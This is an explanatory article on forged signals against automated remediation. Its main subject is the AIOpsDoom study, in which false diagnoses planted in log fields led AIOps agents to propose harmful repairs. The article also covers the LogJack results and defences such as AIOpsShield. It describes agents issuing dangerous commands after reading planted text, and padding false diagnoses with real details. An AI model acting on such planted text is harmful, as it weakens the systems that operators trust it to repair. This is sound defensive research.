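# Forged signals in automated remediation and self-repair systems

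## How automated repair works and who can write its signals

Automated remediation is the use of software to detect and correct faults or attacks in a computer system with little or no human help. The software may restart part of the system, roll it back to an earlier version, change a network route, block an address or delete a file. Cloud providers, software teams, network operators and security companies all run such systems, largely because software can react to a fault faster than an engineer can.

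These systems infer faults from signals, which are the observations a system uses to decide whether to act or what to do. Many signals come from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a computer system records about its own operation. A forged signal is one that an adversary creates or alters to make the system draw a false conclusion. An adversary who can shape that conclusion can sometimes choose the remediation, which the system then carries out with its own permissions. Those permissions may be far wider than the adversary's.

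### One fault, from first record to repair

Suppose a routine release slows an online shop's checkout page. The shop's servers record telemetry throughout. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, divide telemetry into logs, which are text entries about single events such as an error; metrics, which are numbers sampled over time, such as processor load; and traces, which follow one request through every service that handles it.

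A few minutes after the release, the response-time metric rises above a limit the operators set in advance, and the monitoring software raises an alert. The alert reports little more than which metric crossed which limit. To find the cause, an engineer or a program pulls the traces and finds requests waiting on the payment service. That service's logs contain a run of timeouts, which, according to the deployment history, began just after the new version went live. The fix is to roll back to the previous version. Somebody then watches the metric, and if it stays high, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete and the work starts over. When software does all of this and keeps monitoring without waiting for a person, the system is a closed loop.

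If the check at the end of a repair reads only the metric that raised the alert, it cannot distinguish a successful repair from a burst of errors that ended by itself.

### The loop as IBM described it

The classic account of this loop comes from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's head of research, introduced "autonomic computing" in a speech, naming it after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. That October IBM released a manifesto warning that software was becoming too complex for people to run. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Kephart and Chess set out a design that attaches an "autonomic manager" to each thing that needs managing, such as a printer, a database or a whole business service. The manager monitors the thing and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a response and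 executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at all four stages.

Lecture slides by IBM (2004) follow one error through the four stages. An application server emits an event record about a missing file that it depends on. The monitor stage correlates the incoming records and identifies a symptom. The analyse stage uses a decision tree to trace the symptom to a cause that the system can treat, and picks the corrective action. The plan stage turns that action into steps, and the execute stage carries them out.

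Someone has to write the decision tree in the example. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, wrote that finding good rules for when to trigger an automated action was a serious challenge, partly because the conditions may involve several components at once. He expected human experts to need help writing the rules. The narrowness of such rules, though, had an accidental security benefit. A decision tree branches only on the fields its author named and ends in one of the fixes its author listed, so a sentence of English in any other field has no effect.

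Kephart and Chess warned that an adversary who manipulated the high-level policies of a self-managing system could gain much more leverage than in an ordinary system. They suggested that a new branch of computer security might have to deal with the "fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements". They worried mainly about attacks on the goals that people give such systems, whereas a forged signal corrupts the system's observations without changing its goals.

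### When a language model does the analysis

An AIOps (AI for IT operations) agent is a language-model agent that reads telemetry, diagnoses IT faults and proposes or carries out fixes. Pasquini and colleagues describe its cycle as activation, analysis and submission of a solution. This cycle resembles IBM's loop, but without the decision tree in the middle.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, uses a running example much like the slow checkout page. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service. It then runs a few queries on logs, metrics and traces to distinguish between the possible causes, and proposes a mitigation such as switching off the new feature or shifting traffic elsewhere. Any change should then pass policy checks and reach a small part of the system first,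 with conditions for undoing it.

Unlike the decision tree, the agent chooses what to read next, so nobody can list in advance which records will influence a given fix. Much of what it reads is prose: tickets, manuals, programmers' notes on their changes, and free text in log entries. Many agents also have a command shell, as Pasquini and colleagues note, so they can attempt any fix their permissions allow. This flexibility eases the rule-writing problem that Kephart described, but it also gives an adversary more to exploit. Bilal and colleagues count wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe use of tools and prompt manipulation among the new kinds of failure. They add that older methods, which reason over causes and service dependency graphs, can locate faults with less computation and in a form that people can inspect. Operators therefore don't have to give the whole analysis to a language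 model.

### What starts the loop and what selects the fix

The repair loop starts when it receives one kind of signal, the trigger, and uses another, the evidence, to select a fix. An example from Kephart and Chess includes both. An accounting system installs five new software modules, and tests find faulty output in three of them. This failure is the trigger, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A separate component then tries to work out which of the three modules is at fault, using log files as evidence along with a map of the modules' dependencies.

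An adversary may forge either the trigger or the evidence, and the effect depends on the system. Under a fixed rule such as "restart the service when memory use passes 90 per cent", anyone who can raise the memory figure can cause the restart. With an AIOps agent, a false trigger starts an investigation and gives the adversary some influence over its subject, but the outcome still depends on what the agent reads next. Forged evidence can also work without a forged trigger. Pasquini and colleagues found agents that start on an alert, agents that start when a user files a ticket or sends a chat message, and agents that run on a schedule. An adversary can leave forged evidence in the logs for a scheduled agent to read on its next run.

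The makers of current commercial agents are fairly open about what starts them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells the AWS Ops Agent, formerly the DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, an investigation begins from a ticket in a connected system such as ServiceNow, a webhook (an automatic message from another service, such as the monitoring tool Grafana), or a description typed by a person. In one set-up AWS describes, a metric alarm starts the agent, which then queries logs, retrieves the deployment history and compares the metrics with the times of recent releases.

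Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent works from a similar mix. According to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Alerts*, its scanner checks for newly fired alerts every minute, acknowledges each one and opens an investigation that correlates logs, metrics and deployment history. Microsoft also lists tickets from PagerDuty and ServiceNow, and a timed schedule, as possible triggers. PagerDuty, known for paging engineers when something breaks, has its own SRE Agent. In the setup PagerDuty describes, a breach of a monitoring limit starts the agent, which checks the failing traces and recent code changes, then gives the engineer on duty a diagnosis.

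Some of these channels authenticate their messages. In an example from AWS re:Post's *Automated network incident response using Network Flow Monitor*, an alarm fires when packets between two machines go unacknowledged for too long, and the message to the agent carries a cryptographic code that only a holder of the secret key can produce. The code stops an outsider from sending the agent a fake alarm, but an outsider who causes real delays on the network can still trigger a genuine alarm with a valid code.

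A signal that arrives as a trigger can also become evidence in another investigation. When a new incident resembles one that the AWS agent is already investigating, typically within the past 20 minutes, the agent links the two and passes the new incident's details to the running investigation in what AWS calls a "steering message".

### How outsiders' text gets into telemetry

A stranger can write in a company's internal records because servers keep details of failed requests to help engineers debug them. A log entry for a missing page typically holds the address the visitor asked for and the "user agent", a line in which the browser describes itself. An entry for a failed login holds the user name that somebody typed. The visitor supplies all of these, and can send a false browser description or enter text that doesn't look like a name in the user name field.

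An adversary's control over a log varies from field to field, as Pasquini and colleagues show with logs from a test application, a small social network. When someone requests a page that does not exist, the sender can write anything in the requested address and the referring page. An adversary may also influence the sender's network address, but only within a fixed set of possible values. Pasquini and colleagues use the term telemetry injection for deliberately causing a system to record adversary-chosen content in its own telemetry. This requires an action that produces a record and at least one field in that record that the adversary fills. Actions that cause errors are good candidates because applications commonly record errors along with the user's input. AIOpsDoom, the attack tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, automates the search for such actions.

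Log injection, one precursor of telemetry injection, exploits systems that write untrusted input into logs without cleaning it. Attackers traditionally aimed to break the log format by faking an extra entry, cutting one short or inserting control characters, often to hide a break-in. Strict formatting is a sensible defence against that, but it does not help against telemetry injection, where the entry is well formed and the harmful content is inside one of its fields.

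The other idea is prompt injection, text that an adversary places in a language model's input to change what the model does. The adversary may type it to the model directly or leave it in a web page, document or database that the model will later read. AWS acknowledges the problem in its security documentation and lists logs and resource tags among the data its agent reads during normal work. Planting text in logs is harder than planting it in a web page, though, because the owner of a web page controls all of it, while an outsider writing into telemetry controls only a few fields and usually cannot see whether the server kept the text.

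Telemetry injection in this sense means planting text, which is different from forging a measurement. Someone can forge a measurement by sending thousands of requests for pages that do not exist. The error count rises and is accurate, but the conclusion that the site has broken is false. A measurement forged this way can produce the wrong response from a fixed rule as easily as from a language model. But a number carries little information, so on its own it can only push the system towards a response it was already able to make.

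Text can introduce a cause and a remedy that nobody had considered. A decision tree cannot use it, but a language model may take it as an instruction, as in classic prompt injection, or as plausible advice about what went wrong and how to fix it. Pasquini and colleagues found that advice was more effective than instructions against operations agents. That makes some sense, since an agent looking for an explanation has good reason to use one it finds in the logs.

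### How much access the adversary has

Published attacks assume very different levels of access, and comparing their results without noting this is misleading. Three levels cover most of the range.

- **Public interface only.** The adversary can do what any visitor can: load pages, fill in forms, call public services. Pasquini and colleagues assume this level, with no knowledge of which model the agent uses or which inputs the system logs. Such an adversary can add records but cannot alter or delete existing ones.
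- **A foothold inside the system.** The adversary already runs a malicious program on one of the machines. Pasquini and colleagues place two earlier studies here, one by Molina-Markham and colleagues and one by Burbano and colleagues, both on trained agents that defend networks. In the work by Burbano and colleagues the adversary could create and modify logs and alerts at will.
- **Operator privileges.** The adversary holds the rights of the people who run the system and can change alert rules, response policies or the agent's own instructions. This is roughly the case that troubled Kephart and Chess.

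Attacks that work from the public interface are the most alarming, since anyone on the internet can try them. If the attacker already has a foothold in the system, the attack is best judged by how much damage the automation adds to the break-in. An attacker with operator privileges mostly doesn't need to forge signals, because they can order the harmful action directly, although having the automation perform it may still hide who was responsible.

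### Agents that recommend and agents that act

The possible effects of a forged signal also depend on who applies the fix. Some agents only recommend a remediation, which a person then carries out or approves, while others act on their own. Kephart and Chess expected software to gain autonomy gradually, first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting courses of action, and finally making and carrying out lower-level decisions as people came to trust it.

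Bilal and colleagues describe that passage as a ladder and define each rung. In slightly simplified notation, rung *k* is a triple, $A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k)$, where *R* is the set of tools the agent may use to read, *W* is the set it may use to make changes, and *G* is the set of gates it cannot bypass, such as approvals, policy checks and rules for undoing a change. A read-only assistant has an empty *W*. The top rung is a closed-loop controller that keeps making changes and verifying the results. The definition separates authority from skill, so a better model on the same rung may diagnose more faults but has no more power to change things. Bilal and colleagues judge the evidence so far to be fairly strong for reading and diagnosis and much less complete as agents approach making changes by themselves.

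The commercial agents differ in how much they can do without human approval. PagerDuty's agent, in the arrangement above, stops at a diagnosis and a ranked list of next steps. The AWS agent proposes an exact operation with steps for reversing it, and AWS states that "nothing runs until you approve". Microsoft lets customers choose between approval and autonomous action.

Approval protects a system only to the extent that the approver checks evidence other than the agent's own account. Pasquini and colleagues chose harmful fixes that resemble common, valid ones because a person might be reviewing them. If the agent based its diagnosis on a forged log entry, an engineer who checks the proposed fix against that diagnosis is still relying on the forged entry.

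## Planted log entries that mislead operations agents

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsDoom to test whether an attacker with only an ordinary visitor's access could choose the repair that an AIOps agent proposes. In their tests, presented at USENIX Security 2026, the agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of runs.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

AIOpsDoom first browses the application as a visitor would and lists the places that accept input. The adversary chooses a repair that would weaken the system and writes a short false diagnosis that leads to it. The tool then sends requests that are likely to fail, with the diagnosis in fields that the server might record. The adversary cannot see which fields are recorded, so the tool tries as many as it can.

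The failed requests trigger the agent as well as supplying the evidence it reads. In the main tests, an alert started the agent when the application returned more than 100 errors within a minute. AIOpsDoom usually causes that many errors just by planting its text, so the adversary rarely needs a separate step to start the agent.

Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail one run on a small social network, with an agent that used GPT-4o. The agent spent four steps on metrics such as dropped packets and memory use. On the fifth, it opened the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. It then checked the traces and reported that the web server was too old for the site's encryption settings and should be upgraded from a software source that the adversary had named. The errors actually came from the adversary's own requests, and installing the upgrade would let the adversary run any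 software they chose on the server.

### A false diagnosis instead of a command

Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. In machine learning, reward hacking means meeting an objective through a shortcut that its designers did not intend, usually by exploiting an accidental flaw. Here the adversary creates the shortcut. An operations agent has to find a cause and propose a fix, and the planted text supplies an explanation that fits the errors the adversary is causing, along with a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. Accepting these takes less work than continuing to investigate. The name is a little imprecise, since nothing was training or rewarding the agents during the attack.

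Developers train models to resist open commands that try to replace their task. A false diagnosis leaves the task unchanged and gives the agent false evidence, so it could mislead even an agent that never obeys instructions found in logs. To resist it, the agent has to check whether the claim about the server is true.

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues collected ten stock prompt injections from public sources, attached a harmful repair to each and planted them with the same tool. They used the configuration that had been easiest to attack and switched off GPT-4o's external safety filters. None of the attacks succeeded. The agent identified the entries as malicious in 53.6 per cent of runs, and in one published example it also recommended limiting requests from the suspicious addresses. It ignored the text in 42.9 per cent of runs and ran out of allowed actions in the rest.

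The zero success rate comes from about 30 runs on one configuration, so the true rate could be as high as roughly 10 per cent. The baseline was also weak, because several of the ten injections were chatbot tricks about novels, role-play or student work, with no connection to a failing server. The comparison is good evidence that stock injections fail against these agents, but it provides little evidence about commands written to look like routine operations text.

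### The 180 runs

The three applications came from AIOpsLab, a benchmark suite that imitates online services an operations team might run. They were a social network made of more than twenty small services, an online shop for astronomy equipment, and a hotel booking site. Pasquini and colleagues tested each application with two agent frameworks, ReAct and Flash. ReAct has the model reason explicitly between tool calls, while Flash adds workflow supervision and can draw on past failures. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. Each agent had access to telemetry and a command shell, and had 35 actions to submit a solution.

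The adversary wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade a service to a version with known security holes, or weaken a configuration setting, for instance by removing encryption from the checks that services run on each other. Combining these three repairs with three applications, two frameworks and two models gave 36 combinations, each run five times on freshly deployed machines.

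The attack counted as successful if the agent's final remediation, whether recommended or carried out, matched the one the adversary wanted. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether the two matched. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 14 per cent, though deciding whether two remediations are the same is easy for a model.

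The design probably helped the attack because none of the applications had a real fault. The adversary had produced the errors, and the correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending bad requests. The agents therefore had no genuine breakdown to consider as an alternative to the planted explanation.

### How often the agents fell for it

Over all 180 runs the attack success rate was 90 per cent. The averages for each part of the design were:

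| Varied factor | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Astronomy shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Framework | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Malicious software source | 88% |
| | Weaker configuration | 88% |
| | Downgrade | 93% |

Downgrades may have done best because they look most like ordinary incident work.

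Koetzle and Pasquini's article *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* gives a slightly different overall average of 89.2 per cent. RSAC, the security conference company whose researchers led the study, published the article. The 89.2 per cent figure matches an earlier version of the study, which covered 120 runs and left out the astronomy shop.

Changing what started the agent made little difference. Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack against Flash with GPT-4.1. When they replaced the error alert with one for failed logins, the attack worked in all ten runs on the social network. They also ran the agent on a timed schedule with no alert, and the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs across the three applications.

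### Why some runs failed

Pasquini and colleagues sorted the failed attacks into three kinds. Sometimes the planted text never reached the agent, because either the application did not log it or the agent did not read the entries that contained it. Sometimes the agent read the text but ignored all or most of it. In about four of the 180 runs, the agent recognised an attack.

The hotel site resisted more because it records so little of what visitors send. An outsider can get text only into its traces, and there only as part of a web address. Web addresses cannot hold spaces or much ordinary punctuation, so software swaps these for codes, and the false diagnosis reached the agent as a garbled string. In nearly half of the failed hotel runs the agent read this string and ignored it. (The chart of failures counts 13 such runs, although an 82 per cent success rate over 60 runs leaves only 11.)

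At the astronomy shop, the attack's usual problem was getting planted entries to the agent, because the shop produces a great deal of telemetry that outsiders cannot write to. AIOpsDoom left only about one planted entry for every 18 requests, compared with three for every four on the social network, but the attack still worked 92 per cent of the time. Limiting the places where a stranger can write evidently does not help much if the agent is likely to come across one of them.

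Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant pairing, still proposed the harmful repair in 82.2 per cent of runs. Run-by-run results in the extended version show that most of the gap between the two models comes from the hotel site, where the attack succeeded in 28 of 30 runs against GPT-4o and 21 of 30 against GPT-4.1. On the social network the counts were 30 and 28. These results suggest that GPT-4.1 was mainly better at ignoring text that arrived damaged. On the two applications where the text could arrive in readable form, the attack succeeded against Flash with GPT-4.1 in 28 of 30 runs. Pasquini and colleagues read the gap more broadly, as a sign that more capable models are safer.

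### Detectors that missed the text

Operators can put a prompt-injection detector, a separate model that flags suspicious text, between the telemetry and the agent. Pasquini and colleagues tested three of these detectors on the planted entries. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every one, while DataSentinel, an academic detector trained with adaptive attackers in mind, caught 15 per cent. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry, but this is weak evidence of accuracy for the two that flagged nothing.

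Koetzle and Pasquini think the planted text got through because it is too unlike the attacks in the detectors' training data, not because the products are broken. On its own, a sentence that blames an outdated server and recommends an upgrade is ordinary maintenance advice that might appear in a real ticket. It is suspicious because it appears in a field where a visitor should have typed a name. The detectors judged each line separately and had no record of which fields outsiders had filled in. AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, uses such a record to remove outsiders' text before the agent reads it.

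### True details in a false diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues saw agents often add real details about the system to the planted explanation, apparently to make the supposed cause fit the system they were examining. In the social network run described above, the agent looked up the web server's exact name and version, neither of which was in the planted text, and included them in its report.

An engineer who checks the version number in such a report will find it correct. That doesn't show that the version caused the errors, but accurate details make the report look like the product of a real investigation. A better check is whether the same version was running without trouble an hour earlier. Pasquini and colleagues expect the added details to make human reviewers, and models acting as reviewers, more likely to approve a harmful repair. They did not test the reports on working engineers,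 so the size of the effect is unknown.

### From test systems to live ones

Pasquini and colleagues ran all of these tests in isolated environments with default settings and did not attack a commercial agent or a company's live systems. They assumed a defender who had never heard of the technique, which was reasonable for the first study of its kind but becomes less so as more people learn of the study. They also counted a harmful recommendation as a success even if a human approver would have rejected it.

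Other features of the design may understate the danger. AIOpsDoom did not adjust its text in response to the target's behaviour, and each run counted separately, whereas a real attacker can try again. Flash with GPT-4.1 on the hotel site was the hardest combination to attack, yet the attack still succeeded in 9 of 15 runs. If every attempt independently had that 60 per cent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. However, each attempt also gives the agent or an engineer another chance to notice the attack.

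Other evidence does not fill the gap. Bilal and colleagues single out AIOpsDoom as a direct test of manipulated telemetry against operations agents, and note that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents that use tools. The 90 per cent figure therefore measures how readily these agents accepted a false diagnosis once it was in their telemetry, and is a poor guide to how often an attack on a real company would compromise a server.

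### Newer models

Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with much stronger models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the AIOpsDoom tests on models from 2026. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested eight models as cloud debugging agents that April. The agents could read logs and issue commands, but the test software intercepted the commands so that none ran. Shah wrote 32 harmful texts and placed them directly in the logs and error reports instead of inserting them through a public interface. Each text contained a command for the agent to run, and most resembled routine operations material.

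The table below shows the results when the prompt asked the agent to investigate and fix problems. The last column covers ten harmless texts that Shah included as a control.

| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
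| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Results vary far more between models than in the AIOpsDoom study, and the two most resistant models were among the newer ones. The attack success rate for GPT-4o was 52.5 per cent in Shah's study and 96 per cent in Pasquini and colleagues'. These figures don't conflict, because Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command, while Pasquini and colleagues accepted any equivalent repair.

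Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, and it flagged an injection in 72 per cent of trials. But in about a fifth of trials it issued a dangerous command of its own, which it never did on harmless text, so the planted entries apparently still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6's results are harder to interpret because it issued dangerous commands about as often when it was not under attack. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the agent to report its findings and carry out no fixes reduced exact copying of planted commands to below 2 per cent for every model except Llama, which still copied them 30 per cent of the time.

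Shah also found that GPT-4o resisted one crude override in all five trials but obeyed a command disguised as a standard procedure in all five, which makes the AIOpsDoom baseline look too reassuring. Detectors again did badly. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts without the surrounding log formatting. This adds a cause to the one Koetzle and Pasquini give, because it shows that even a familiar kind of attack can escape a detector when it sits among timestamps and error codes.

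Tests on security logs support the same conclusion, although they did not cover the repair stage. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, planted prompt injections in logs that three production models analysed. The aims included hiding an intruder's activity and raising false alarms, and the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) also covers security log analysis, but only with the older GPT-4o mini and without agents that can act.

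*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration by the security company Straiker in which an operations agent applied a fix planted in forged telemetry, letting ransomware into a mock online shop. Straiker sells a defence against such attacks and did not name the model. It also gave the agent very broad permissions and let it act without human approval.

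## Removing outsiders' text from logs before an agent reads them

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues published with their attack, requires the defender to identify in advance which telemetry fields an outsider can fill. The software then replaces whatever those fields contain with a neutral label before the agent reads them. Unlike the detectors that missed the planted diagnoses, it does not judge the text, so it replaces a customer's real name as well as a false diagnosis.

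### Finding the fields

Before deploying the agent, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and request generator on the application, with a harmless marker word in place of the false diagnosis. Defenders know their own application, so they can add any pages or services the crawler missed. AIOpsShield then collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including copies with different capitalization or encoded in base64. If a field contains the marker, an outsider can write to that field.

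AIOpsShield makes a template from each such entry, a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. Much telemetry has a strict format with named fields, so a program can derive the template directly. For loosely worded log messages, a language model writes the pattern. Because an attacker's text will not look like a single marker word, AIOpsShield first creates five versions of the message, replacing the marker in each with a random string drawn from all printable characters. The model must write one pattern that fits all five. If the pattern fails a check, the model gets an error message and tries again.

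The model also names each varying part, and AIOpsShield labels the parts that held the marker as untrusted. Outsiders cannot tamper with the templates at this stage, because the entries contain only the defender's own test input.

### One log line from start to finish

Suppose a shop's server writes this (invented) line when someone tries to log in under a name it does not know:

> 14:02:11 warning: login failed, user maria.lopez not registered, code 41

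During setup the defender tried to log in with the marker as the user name, and a line of the same form appeared with the marker in it. The template therefore has three varying parts, the time, the user name and the code, of which only the user name is untrusted. When the agent asks for the logs, AIOpsShield matches the line to the template and passes on this version:

> 14:02:11 warning: login failed, user User#7 not registered, code 41

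If the same name appears an hour later, or in an investigation the following week, it becomes User#7 again, so the agent can tell whether forty failed logins came from one customer or forty. If someone typed a false diagnosis into the username field, it might become User#8, and the agent would learn only that an unregistered user had tried to log in. Engineers can still read the original line in the log store.

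### Why operations work suits this defence

Pasquini and colleagues consider prompt injection in general unsolved, but they think operations work is easier to protect. They assume that an application produces telemetry in a limited number of forms, which the defender can list before deployment, and that software can parse those forms into their parts. They also assume that what users type matters little for diagnosis, so the agent can do without it.

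Removing outsiders' text depends mostly on the assumption that the agent can do its job without it. An agent investigating a slow payment service rarely needs to know what a customer typed as a name, but one that answers questions about web pages has to read the pages.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of cleaning. They stripped characters such as quotation marks and brackets from untrusted fields in emails, calendar entries and discussions of code. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent, because the fields also held web addresses and file paths that the tasks needed.

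Pasquini and colleagues tested whether AIOpsShield makes an agent worse at its normal work. They gave the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, with no attack under way, and ran each task three times with the defence and three times without. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The test was narrow, though. The agent never solved five of the twelve tasks under either condition, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm. All twelve tasks covered just two faults, a service set to the wrong network port and a missing user account in a database, and neither depends on what visitors type. The test also left out the astronomy shop, the application that needed the most templates.

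Diagnosing some real faults requires the text that outsiders supplied. If a new release crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the agent will see User#7, User#31 and User#90 fail but cannot tell what their names have in common. If a release breaks a link, the agent will see thousands of requests for one missing page without learning which page it is. An agent working alone cannot look up the raw entries as an engineer could. Pasquini and colleagues did not test faults of this sort, so their result supports the assumption only for faults inside the system.

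### The attacks repeated

AIOpsShield's setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the astronomy shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their main attacks, which had previously succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. None succeeded, because AIOpsShield replaced every piece of planted text before it reached the agent.

That result is less general than it looks, because the attack and the defence used the same crawler and request generator, so setup had probably already found any field that AIOpsDoom could reach. The rerun is good evidence that the templates work on known fields, but weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who explores the application by other means. Nobody appears to have repeated the test independently. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the result as reported.

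### What can get past the templates

AIOpsShield changes only log entries that match a template, so if setup missed an entry, any outsider's text in it reaches the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues think a thorough defender will miss few entries, since defenders can read the application's source code and outsiders usually can't. That advantage shrinks if the code is open source or has leaked. It also shrinks over time, because any release may add a log message that has no template, and Bilal and colleagues describe service graphs and deployment pipelines as changing continuously. The defender would have to repeat the setup with each release, which is practical when most of it is automatic.

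A template can also be wrong. Pasquini and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that a model-written pattern will work correctly on every possible input, and they recommend that a person check the patterns. An engineer could review 132 patterns, but a company with hundreds of services would have far more.

Some messages may have too little structure for any template. This did not happen in the three test applications, but Shah placed 12 of the 32 harmful texts in LogJack in error reports and build output, where long free text is common. Replacing a whole report with a label would stop the attack, but the agent could no longer read the report's contents.

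Tickets raise the same difficulty. A customer who reports that a page won't load is an outsider, but the agent needs to read what the customer wrote. AIOpsShield doesn't solve this problem, and it doesn't stop an adversary who can add a malicious tool to the agent's toolbox or compromise the agent's software suppliers. Pasquini and colleagues recommend several layers of defence against attackers that strong.

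### Clean text and misleading counts

With AIOpsShield in place, an adversary can no longer suggest a repair. But because AIOpsShield doesn't change the number of errors, the adversary can still trigger an alert and send the agent looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

An agent that sees the errors without the planted text may do something needless. In the baseline test with stock prompt injections, the agents that ignored the planted text usually proposed a remedy for the flood of errors. Such a remedy could be sensible, like limiting requests from the senders, or needless, like reconfiguring a healthy server. Pasquini and colleagues did not report what the protected agents proposed. Cleaning may also make the attack harder for the agent to recognise, because it removes the strange text in the user name field, which was one of the clues.

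Some attacks contain no text to remove. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have run successfully. An adversary sends false reports of failure for the safe libraries and of success for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Every field in those reports could be well formed, so the remedy is to check the numbers against other evidence.

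### Defences that leave the text in place

Most other defences let the model read untrusted text and try to stop it from following instructions in that text. The simplest put markers around the text or label it as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful but says they do not create "a hard security boundary", because the model still receives instructions and data together as ordinary language. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. This proof does not limit AIOpsShield in the fields it covers, because the model never receives the untrusted text.

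Imperfect separation can still be quite good. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in data, and the strongest earlier model of this kind, Meta-SecAlign, gave way to the best attacks more than 95 per cent of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, traced part of the weakness to its training, which kept the model close to the original, unprotected model's responses to inputs that contained an attack. They changed the target. If $x$ is a clean input and $x'$ is the same input with an instruction planted in it, the ideal model satisfies

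$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x') = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to each possible response to $x$. In words, the ideal model responds to the attacked input as the original model would have responded without the attack. The right-hand side is available during training, because the trainers plant the instructions themselves and so have the clean version.

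Chen and colleagues also trained their model on much stronger attacks. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal tasks, against an attacker with 800 attempts at each task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 78.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign. They found no noticeable loss of ability on ordinary work.

The method has two limitations for operations agents. First, it assumes that somebody tells the model which input is untrusted, but a single log line mixes trusted and untrusted text. AIOpsShield's setup could supply those labels, so the two defences might work well together. Second, Chen and colleagues trained and tested the model against planted instructions, but a false diagnosis need not contain an instruction.

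Choi and colleagues tested attacks on agents that ran on GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of attempts, whichever defence the agent used. False data disguised as trusted data, such as a comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer, succeeded in up to 50 per cent. A planted diagnosis is similar to this disguised data, but it doesn't have to look like anyone's work.

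A stricter approach divides the work between two models. In CaMeL (2025), one model writes the plan as a program from the user's request, and another reads the untrusted data but cannot change the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL did much better on security in AgentDojo than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. CaMeL's strictest form also tracks how untrusted data indirectly influences later steps. In tests by Choi and colleagues, this form stopped all the false data but completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for an agent without added defences.

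Fixing a plan in advance seems poorly suited to incident response, where the next step depends on what the last log showed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that this dependence is often overlooked. Most benchmarks spell out the whole task in the prompt, so a defence can block what the agent observes and still score well. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent had to act on its observations, none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. AIOpsShield also blocks observations, but only in selected fields, and this works only as long as the agent can do without those fields.

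### When the attacker's text is the evidence

That condition is hardest to meet in security work. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI systems that investigate security alerts, which read similar logs in a similar way. Their defence is harder to apply there. *Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that security logs record what attackers did, and that the fields attackers write are often what an analyst most needs to see. For example, a web address may contain an obvious attempt to break into a database. If the defence replaces that address with a label, the agent sees a routine request.

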